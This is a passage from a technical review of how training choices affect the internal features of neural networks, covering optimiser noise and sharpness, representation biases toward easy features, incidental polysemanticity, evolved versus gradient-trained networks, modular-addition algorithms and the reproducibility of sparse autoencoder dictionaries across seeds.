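For the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this is 9 − 999 = −990. The negative sign means that Adam's memory biases training towards sharper regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Mini-batch noise adds a term that can counteract this bias. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the theory predicts that raising β₂ leads to sharper regions when batches are large and flatter regions when batches are small.

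Cattaneo and Shigida saw this reversal in a language model with 280 million weights, trained in a single pass over about 25 billion tokens. Noise can therefore influence which region Adam reaches even when no text repeats. This need not contradict Vyas and colleagues. They also saw outputs differ more while the batch sizes differed, but the extra difference disappeared once the batch sizes were equal.

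The theory is approximate, and Cattaneo and Shigida claim only that it predicts the direction of the effect. It places the reversal near twice the "simple noise scale", the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of their mean. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) points out that the usual argument for using this scale to choose a batch size assumes plain SGD, so the argument may not hold for Adam.

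### Equal loss in different models

Language models with the same loss can respond differently to further training. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. They trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on code. When the two models performed equally well on code, loss on the original kind of text had risen by 0.5 in the AdamW model and by 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models that had the same loss before fine-tuning.

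The step size had a similar effect. Engineers usually reduce it towards the end of training. Doing so over the last 20% gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but doing so over only the last 5% led to less forgetting. Keeping the step size high for longer also keeps the noise strong for longer, because the strength of the noise depends on η/B. But large steps limit sharpness in full-batch training too, because gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds about 2/η. The result therefore does not show that noise reduced the forgetting.

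The link between step-size decay and sharpness is uncertain. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, had similar sharpness with and without decay. This contradicts the paper's other results, but the training run lasted only 2,000 steps and used different data from the model's original training.

Sharpness and forgetting can differ between networks with the same loss, but none of these three quantities measures features. Two networks could have the same loss and sharpness but use different hidden units for the same task.

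### Testing the features themselves

An experiment on features would have to vary the noise alone and then compare hidden layers as well as outputs. Researchers could train a small language model without weight decay and save copies at several points, including the very start, in case noise does its work early. From each point they would continue training in three ways:

- with small batches
- with batches so large that the noise is negligible
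- with the same large batches and an explicit gradient penalty, computed on small blocks

All copies would use the same step size and number of steps. Each would finish with a short period of large batches and no penalty, so that leftover jitter would not count as a difference. Training several small-batch copies that differed only in the order of the text would show how much features vary by chance. Repeating the experiment with many passes over a small dataset would test whether the number of passes matters.

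Researchers would compare only copies with equal loss and nearly identical outputs. They would match hidden units and directions across copies, then check that removing matched features changes the output in the same way. If the small-batch copies shared features that the large-batch copies lacked, noise would be selecting features. If the copies trained with the penalty also had those features, the average effect of the noise would be enough to select them, without any randomness. If the groups differed no more than copies within a group, the golden path hypothesis would hold for features as well as outputs, at least for that model and dataset.

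## Do features change when only the training changes?

Several groups have compared hidden layers directly while holding the task, or the finished network's outputs, nearly fixed. They changed the order of training, the random start, the optimiser or the whole search method, but few varied mini-batch noise. In two of the comparisons, the main runs had no mini-batch noise because the method labelled SGD used the full dataset at every step.

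### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a list of random bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit. The hard feature was the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. The remaining bits were irrelevant. In the main runs, four inputs carried copies of the easy bit, to match the four inputs that determined the hard feature. Using a single copy gave similar results.

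The networks had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and a separate output for each feature. After training on 4,096 examples, they predicted both features correctly on held-out inputs. They learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. The output layer computed both features from the same 64 units, so one might expect the two to account for similar amounts of the units' activity.

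To measure this, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the units' activity from one feature, then calculated the share of the total variance in activity that the prediction explained. Suppose a layer has two units, and both features take the values +1 and −1. If one unit's activity is 3 times the easy feature and the other's equals the hard feature, the variances are 9 and 1. The easy feature then explains 90% of the variance and the hard feature 10%. An output layer with weights of 1/3 and 1 would still recover both features exactly.

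The trained networks in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had a similar imbalance. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Most units responded mainly to the easy feature, including those that carried the most information about the hard one.

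The hard feature's representation was also sparser, meaning that a regression decoding the feature from the hidden layer relied on fewer units. This was true even when the network learned the hard feature first.

### Changing what the network learns first

The easy feature might dominate only because the network learns it first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they had learned it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature made little difference. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still overtook the hard one soon after being added.

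Part of the remaining gap comes from the measure. A network could work out parity using a unit that counts how many of the four bits are on, but the count averages 2 whether parity is odd or even, so parity explains none of the unit's variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate label for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four bits. These labels explain all the variance of any unit that depends only on those bits, whatever it computes from them. The easy feature still explained much more variance in networks that had learned both features together. In networks that had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the four bits behind the hard feature explained slightly more.

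The order of training can therefore change how strongly a network represents a feature without changing how accurately it outputs that feature. Mini-batch noise cannot explain the result, because these runs used all 4,096 examples at every step. But the experiment also changed the objective temporarily, because the loss ignored one feature while a network trained on the other. The final stage had the same objective in every run but began from different weights, so this stage compares starting points, some of which already solved half the task.

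The scale of the random starting weights also mattered, with smaller weights giving the easy feature a somewhat larger advantage. Changing the data had a similar effect to changing the order. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for both. This last comparison varied how often a feature appeared in the data and kept the training procedure the same.

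### Transformers and image classifiers

Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one at a time. One set of tasks used strings of letters. An easy feature was whether a few letters exactly matched a target, and a hard one was whether the number of matching letters was odd. Just before the output, easier features generally explained more variance, as did features that came earlier in the sequence of answers.

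In the encoder, by contrast, no feature of the letter strings explained much variance, and features that depended on more letters tended to explain more. When the inputs were strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket dominated near the output, but nesting depth dominated in the encoder. A researcher who looked at only one layer could reach the wrong conclusion about which feature the model represents most strongly.

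Image classifiers provided a clearer exception. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In a plain convolutional network, colour, the easiest feature, explained the most variance in the last layer before the classifier. In a ResNet, shape explained the most, even though the network still learned colour first and shape last. When they added two more objects for the ResNet to ignore and reduced each answer to two options, colour and texture explained more variance than shape. The preference for easy features is therefore common but not universal, and depends on the architecture and the images as well as the training.

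The transformers and image classifiers were trained with mini-batches and variants of Adam, so the bias is not limited to full-batch training. However, Lampinen and colleagues did not compare runs with different amounts of mini-batch noise.

### What common analysis methods miss

A feature with low variance can be essential to a network's answers and still be easy to overlook. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to simplify hidden activity, finds the directions in which the activity varies most. In the networks trained on bits, the top two directions separated inputs only by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two directions in one network, its output was still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard feature. Adding easy features moved the hard feature further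 down the list, from the third direction with one easy feature to the sixth with four.

Comparisons between networks had a similar problem. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network's hidden layer and correlates the two lists. By this measure, networks that each computed two parity features were less similar to one another than to networks that computed only easy features. Lampinen and colleagues explain that this is partly because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. These can discard different information, so no transformation turns one network's hidden activity exactly into another's. The alignment found across large models could therefore come mostly from shared easy features, and two poorly aligned networks may still compute the same function.

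Interventions were more reliable. For one network, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input, and it left the other answer unchanged unless the multiple was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change. In the two-unit example above, the easy feature's unit has to move from 3 to −3, but the hard feature's unit only from 1 to −1.

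These tests confirm that a feature matters, but researchers first have to suspect that it is there. If they get their candidates from PCA or from the most active units, they will mostly test easy features. Even a successful intervention doesn't rule out that the network also uses a weaker feature the researchers missed.

The imbalance can also affect what new models learn from the hidden activity. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on this activity to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both predicted it well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature. They expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because these models are trained to reconstruct as much of the variance as possible. In the two-unit example, a dictionary that left out the hard feature would lose only 10% of the variance. They did not train any sparse autoencoders to test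 this expectation.

### Two features on one neuron by chance

The random starting weights can also determine which features share a neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features than neurons. Lecomte and co-authors (2024) identified another cause, which they call incidental polysemanticity. They studied models with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), random starting weights can draw several features towards the same neuron, and either noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there.

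A small autoencoder shows how this can happen. It has d features and m neurons, and each input contains a single feature with the value 1. Feature i has a weight wᵢₖ for each neuron k. The network uses the same weights to encode the input and to reconstruct it, then applies a ReLU to each output. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute activities of the neurons. If we ignore the other features for now, gradient flow changes each weight at the rate

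4(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)·wᵢₖ − λ·sign(wᵢₖ),

where ‖wᵢ‖² is the sum of the feature's squared weights.

The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the penalty pulls all non-zero weights towards zero at the same rate. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.6 on two neurons and zero on the rest. The larger weight grows at a rate of 0.02 and the smaller one shrinks at a rate of 0.04. The gap widens until the smaller weight reaches zero and the larger one settles at about 0.95. Without the penalty, both weights would grow in proportion and the feature would stay spread over two neurons.

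Each feature therefore tends to end up on the neuron where its starting weight was largest in absolute value. With random starting weights, two features have a 1/m chance of ending up on the same neuron. If their weights on it have the same sign, each feature produces an unwanted output for the other, and the gradient pushes them apart. If the signs are opposite, the unwanted output is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. No error remains to separate them, and the loss is exactly the same as if each had its own neuron.

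Of the d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs, we should therefore expect about

d(d − 1)/(4m)

to share a neuron permanently. With 100 features, this is about 25 pairs if there are 100 neurons and between two and three pairs if there are 1,000. If the number of neurons is a fixed multiple of the number of features, the expected number of pairs grows in proportion to the features. This agrees with the result of Lecomte and co-authors as *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises it: a constant fraction of features collide, even when there are more neurons than features.

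In this example, the data, the objective and the update rule are the same in every run, so only the random start determines which features share a neuron. The start has this effect only because the penalty forces each feature onto a single neuron. Noise can replace the penalty, but it acts on the neurons' activity, so the result does not support the view that mini-batch noise selects features.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) started its networks with biases that were negative on average, which makes neurons harder to activate, and used no penalty on activity. These networks became about as monosemantic, meaning that their neurons respond to a single feature, as the best networks trained with an ℓ1 penalty, and their loss was no higher. So the starting point alone can produce much of the effect of an explicit penalty, at least in small models.

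A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a network has too few neurons for its features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes the stricter test of recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons. The autoencoder with 100 features and 100 neurons would fail this test, because some of its neurons represent several features while others go unused.

### Changing the optimiser

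Pascanu, Martens and colleagues propose choosing an optimiser for the kind of solution it produces, much as engineers already choose architectures. If they are right, switching optimisers should change hidden features even when the task and accuracy stay the same.

Lampinen and colleagues found that changing only the training sometimes changes the features a network learns. In their basic networks, all the optimisers they tried gave the easy feature a similar advantage. The optimisers' results diverged when they added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. With moderate dropout, networks trained with SGD or AdaGrad still favoured the easy feature, but those trained with Adam and several other optimisers slightly favoured the hard one.

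The difference appeared only at the end of training. The easy feature still dominated under every optimiser when the networks were already 90–95% accurate on the hard feature. The reversal may also be limited to simple networks, since transformers trained on letter strings kept their usual preferences with dropout.

This is good evidence that the optimiser can affect the strength of features, but it does not explain how. Switching from SGD to Adam changes the relative size of each weight's steps and the speed of learning. Dropout adds randomness from the units, not from the choice of examples. Jacobs and Montúfar's teacher–student experiments are easier to interpret because they vary the norm that the update rule favours.

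### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

The most striking differences come from networks found by entirely different methods. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained by gradient descent with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position as input and output its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated and combined the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections.

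One of the results was a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that produced it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers, then trained the same layered architecture from random weights to reproduce the picture. The two pictures looked identical. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, the activity of every hidden neuron can also be drawn as a picture, which made the networks easy to compare.

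In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons formed an irregular patchwork, and the two sides became symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the first organisation a unified factored representation and the second a fractured entangled representation. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured kind, possibly in large models too.

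The function |x| illustrates what "unified" means. A network can compute it as k·(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) with k = 1, or as k₁·ReLU(x) + k₂·ReLU(−x) with k₁ = k₂ = 1. Raising k to 1.1 steepens both sides equally, but raising k₁ to 1.1 steepens only the right side, because the second network stores each side's slope separately.

Kumar and colleagues tested for this by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In an evolved apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the picture at once or broke its symmetry. The results were similar for a butterfly, and trained networks that used only ReLU units also had disorganised hidden layers.

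A simple rotation, in which the trained networks have the same organisation spread across combinations of neurons, is unlikely to explain the difference, though Kumar and colleagues did not test every possible rotation. They found that the principal components of the trained skull network's hidden activity were only slightly more orderly than individual neurons. They also changed weights along random directions, which does not favour any particular set of neurons. The evolved network still produced recognisable variations, and the trained one still produced distortions.

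### What the comparison changed

Kumar and colleagues call their method SGD, but they trained each network for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels of the picture at every step, so their results provide no evidence about mini-batch noise. Almost everything else differed between the two methods. Picbreeder used mutation instead of gradients, let its networks grow, had no target picture and relied on human choices.

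The human choices make the comparison less fair than it first appears. Visitors could keep breeding a picture only if some of its mutations were appealing, so Picbreeder favoured networks in which small changes had attractive effects. The weight tests measure much the same property. The loss used in gradient descent measured only how well the pixels matched, so it did not favour networks in which changing a weight opens a mouth neatly. Kumar and colleagues also judged the results by eye, using three pictures that people had found worth keeping. They published every weight test, so others can check their selection, but gave no numerical score for how fractured a network is.

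Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether setting a goal in advance is itself harmful. As Kumar and colleagues describe the results, NEAT produced networks with more neurons and connections when it had to reproduce Picbreeder images without human guidance. This suggests that the fixed target matters as well as the use of gradients, although a larger network is not necessarily more fractured.

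*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with vision-language models, which can judge images. The network for one skull evolved this way was less fractured than the gradient-trained network, but its neurons didn't correspond neatly to features such as the mouth or eyes. The two networks also produced different skulls, so the comparison did not hold the output fixed.

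Architecture may also be part of the explanation. The layered version of the evolved network has many possible connections that the original lacks, and gradient descent could use all of them. Kumar and colleagues tried to train the original, sparser wiring from random weights too, but all three runs got stuck before reproducing the skull. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find compositional solutions, which build a picture from reusable parts, within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. If so, gradient descent does not inevitably produce the disorder found in the trained skull.

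It is unclear whether these findings apply to large models, since a network that learns a single picture has little reason to treat symmetry as a general rule. Kumar and colleagues accept that many examples might lead a network to unify its representation, and suggest testing this by training on two, four or eight skulls. For language models, they cite GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for the two cases. GPT-4 answered both correctly. They argue that this does not prove it had a single procedure, since the skull network's output also looked perfect even though its representation was not unified. That is a fair point, but it also means that correct answers can't count against their hypothesis, so testing it on large models requires evidence about their internal representations.

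### Whether the difference matters later

If two networks give the same outputs, differences in their representations may show up only when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with networks that computed |x|. Using only inputs of zero or above, they retrained each network to produce a different slope, then to restore the original one. After many such cycles, they measured the error on negative inputs.

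Networks built by hand to have a unified representation forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch. The same was true of evolved Picbreeder networks compared with gradient-trained copies. But retraining could still destroy the unified representation if the new slope was too far from the old one.

As a further control, Lehman and Stanley used an additional loss to train new networks to copy a unified representation. These networks also forgot less, so evolution is not essential to the benefit. But the additional loss changes the objective, so the control doesn't show that ordinary training would ever select such a representation. Lehman and Stanley also co-authored the paper by Kumar and colleagues, so this is not an independent test.

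Storing a rule twice does not by itself cause forgetting. In the second version of |x| above, retraining on positive inputs changes only k₁, so the left side stays the same. Retraining would damage the left side only if some units affected both sides in unrelated ways, which is the "entangled" part of the hypothesis.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

Networks can also differ in the algorithm they use. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier work had found networks that solve such problems by adding angles. If each number sits at its hour, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. To add two angles u and v this way, a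 network has to multiply their cosines and sines, because cos(u + v) = cos u·cos v − sin u·sin v.

Other networks with similar structures used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead. The point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the halfway point is at 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have halfway points on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer.

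The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, the point halfway between 4 and 10 is the centre, which lies on every such line. A second copy of the algorithm can help by placing neighbouring numbers 60° apart instead of 30°, which puts 4 and 10 in the same place. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often ran several imperfect copies in parallel.

This shows that networks can learn different internal algorithms for a simple task, even when every input has a single correct answer. However, Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as width and attention strength varied. These are changes to the architecture, so the switches are not evidence that SGD noise, or any other part of the training procedure, determined the algorithm.

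Whether the networks differ also depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, but only 2 also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4.

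In both Clock and Pizza networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and combining the groups singles out the correct one. In one Pizza network, for example, a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded to the numbers 4 above and below it. A claim that the network narrows down the answer in this way would hold for both, but a claim that it multiplies cosines would hold only for the Clock.

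## Do sparse autoencoders recover the same features twice?

Many claims about the features of language models rest on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which add a second selection step. Training the network selects its weights, and with them the activity of its hidden units. Training an SAE then selects a dictionary to describe that activity. In the experiments below, researchers usually trained several SAEs on one frozen network. In that setup, any disagreement between the dictionaries comes from the SAEs, and the experiments don't test whether a differently trained network would have had other features.

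### Reconstruction and sparsity

Let x be the activations of one layer for one token of text. The encoder turns x into a much longer list h, with one number for each dictionary entry, and the decoder turns h back into an approximation of x:

h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D·h + b_D.

Each column of W_D is a dictionary entry, which is a direction in the space of activations, and h gives the strength of each entry. The standard loss, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write it, is

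‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the strengths. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a less accurate reconstruction. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually fixes the columns at length 1. TopK SAEs, a newer type, drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero.

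The SAE training objective explicitly includes sparsity, so we don't need an implicit bias to explain why SAE descriptions are sparse. The open question is which of many sparse dictionaries training finds.

### Why many dictionaries do equally well

Two dictionaries can have the same loss and still differ in more than the order of their entries. Suppose that in some plane the activations lie evenly around a circle, and that three entries 120° apart describe them. If we rotate the encoder and decoder together by 60° in that plane, neither term of the loss changes on average, because every direction is equally common in the data. But the old and new dictionaries share no entry in the plane. Each new entry is 60° from the nearest old one, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

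The sparsity penalty can also merge features. For example, a network might represent "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular directions, and the word "lion" might activate both with strength 1. Two separate entries would add 2 to the penalty, but a single entry pointing halfway between the two directions would reconstruct the same activation and add only √2, or about 1.41. An SAE may therefore learn a "lion" entry that includes the initial letter, and its "starts with L" entry will then not activate on "lion". Researchers call this feature absorption. If different runs absorb different words at a similar loss, their dictionaries will differ.

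*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves bounds on how many samples are enough to guarantee that a sparse dictionary is unique, but leaves open when the usual algorithms converge. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the strengths can be recovered uniquely only if the dictionary meets certain conditions, such as no two entries being too similar, and it is unclear whether SAEs learn dictionaries that do. The same paper suggests that an SAE's simple encoder cannot compute the best strengths even when the dictionary is known.

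Two runs can therefore disagree because several dictionaries are equally good, or because one is best and training gets stuck before reaching it. Longer training or a better algorithm might solve the second problem, but no amount of optimisation would help on the circle, where every rotation has the same loss.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often two training runs learn the same features. They trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, the number that sets the random starting weights.

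The comparison of two dictionaries used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every entry in one with a different entry in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. It was run once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. An entry counted as shared if both runs paired it with the same entry and both similarities were at least 0.7.

For one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries each shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries each shared 30%. The similarities between entries fell into a high cluster and a low one, so the cutoff for counting an entry as shared separates two distinct groups.

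Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that with any modest number of SAEs, some entries will appear in only one.

Many of the unmatched entries look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model predicted which passages activated the entry with 86.5% accuracy. The entry's closest available partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary would not have found the citation entry. Shared entries had better explanations on average, but an entry with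 a good explanation may still not reappear in another run.

An earlier post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported 53% agreement for the same layer, dictionary size and cutoff, compared with the later 42%, so these percentages depend on details of the set-up. In both experiments the SAEs were trained on the same batches in the same order, so mini-batch noise cannot account for the disagreement between them. Different starting weights were enough to produce different dictionaries. Training from the same starting weights on shuffled data would show how much disagreement mini-batch noise causes.

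Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose therefore suspect that other researchers were able to match entries across adjacent layers of those models partly because the SAEs shared a seed.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and type

Agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose made the dictionaries larger or allowed more active entries per token, and it rose with longer training. They take the rise as evidence that absorption is not the main cause of disagreement, since absorption gets worse with longer training. The EleutherAI post had favoured absorption as an explanation.

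SAEs with ReLU and an ℓ1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies had found that SAEs for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their entries, but those SAEs used ReLU and had smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss. They suggest that TopK makes the disagreement worse because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the weights can replace one of the top k entries with another.

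Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the trade-off in more detail. Their main experiment trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries each on a middle layer of GPT-2, again with the same data order. For every entry in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. For several types of SAE on the same layer, they found:

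| Type | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each entry. At about 60 active entries per token, ReLU is the most stable type but reconstructs worst. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain its stability, because ReLU with 91 active entries explains almost the same variance as TopK with 32 and still has about a ninth as many unstable entries. However, ReLU uses nearly three times as many active entries in that comparison, which makes each description longer.

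An average entry in the main experiment reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model and argue that suitable design choices can produce high consistency. Their score is an average correlation between matched entries, so it does not mean that 80% of entries are shared. If half the entries matched perfectly and the other half scored 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a cutoff of 0.7.

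### What the stable entries do

Gerasimov and colleagues removed entries from the SAE's description and measured the damage. They removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to compensate for stable entries being active about 2.4 times as often. Removing the unstable entries hardly affected the reconstruction, and putting that reconstruction back into GPT-2 made the model's next-token predictions only slightly worse. Removing the stable entries did much more harm, even though far fewer were removed.

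Judging by automatic explanations, unstable entries also tend to track word fragments, punctuation and capital letters, while stable entries more often track phrases. The explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable entries and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable entries and 32% of stable ones.

Some unstable entries could still be important despite these averages. An entry that is active on one token in 10,000 can hardly change the average loss, even if the network depends on it for that token. Similarly, the hard feature in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues explained little variance, yet the networks needed it for half of their answers.

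Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions most used by the unstable entries in one run also accounted well for the unstable entries in other runs. They propose that SAEs often find the same region of activation space but divide it into different entries, as in the example of the circle.

They tested this mechanism on artificial 32-dimensional data. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes.

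In GPT-2 the shared region has far more dimensions than a plane. The unstable entries have an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so knowing the region narrows down the features only modestly. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable entry arises in this way.

A control experiment gives a better reason to take stability seriously. When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, most of the stable entries disappeared and unstable ones dominated. Automatic explanations still scored well on this network, so stability could detect a failure that the explanation scores missed.

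### Longer training and more data

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

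That score is the average similarity between each entry and its closest counterpart in the other dictionary. Even unrelated dictionaries score above zero, because the closest of many random directions is always somewhat similar. Liu reports a final score of 2.44 times the random level, which makes the random level about 0.30. With enough training, SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level at every dictionary size.

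High agreement can also be temporary. SAE training often resets entries that have stopped responding to anything. In Liu's runs, these resets raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, before it fell below the baseline. A researcher who stopped at epoch 10 would have reported high agreement unrelated to the network's features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing time is limited, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the level expected by chance. Longer training brought the decoder directions closer together, but measures of when entries are active and what they do lagged behind.

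Some disagreement remains after long training. In the main set-up of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable entries fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. We would expect this pattern if part of the disagreement came from slow optimisation and the rest from directions that the loss does not determine.

In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference at the smaller budgets. Agreement on entries was not. For Gemma-2-2B, using the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose, they found:

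| Tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant that applies the limit on active entries to a whole batch of tokens. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, whatever the similarity. "Shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7. Having the "same partner" is only weak evidence that two entries have similar meanings. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, the entry from the small run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

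The comparison with a reference run also differs from a comparison between seeds. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched entries have the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same weights. If they did, the percentages probably overstate how well independent runs would agree.

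Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same dictionary under four conditions. The runs must share an underlying objective, the loss on the sample must approach the loss on all possible data, training must approach the best solution for the sample, and all the best solutions must have the same entries. More data ensures only that the sample is representative, so it can't determine which dictionary a run finds when different dictionaries are equally good solutions.

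### Canonical units

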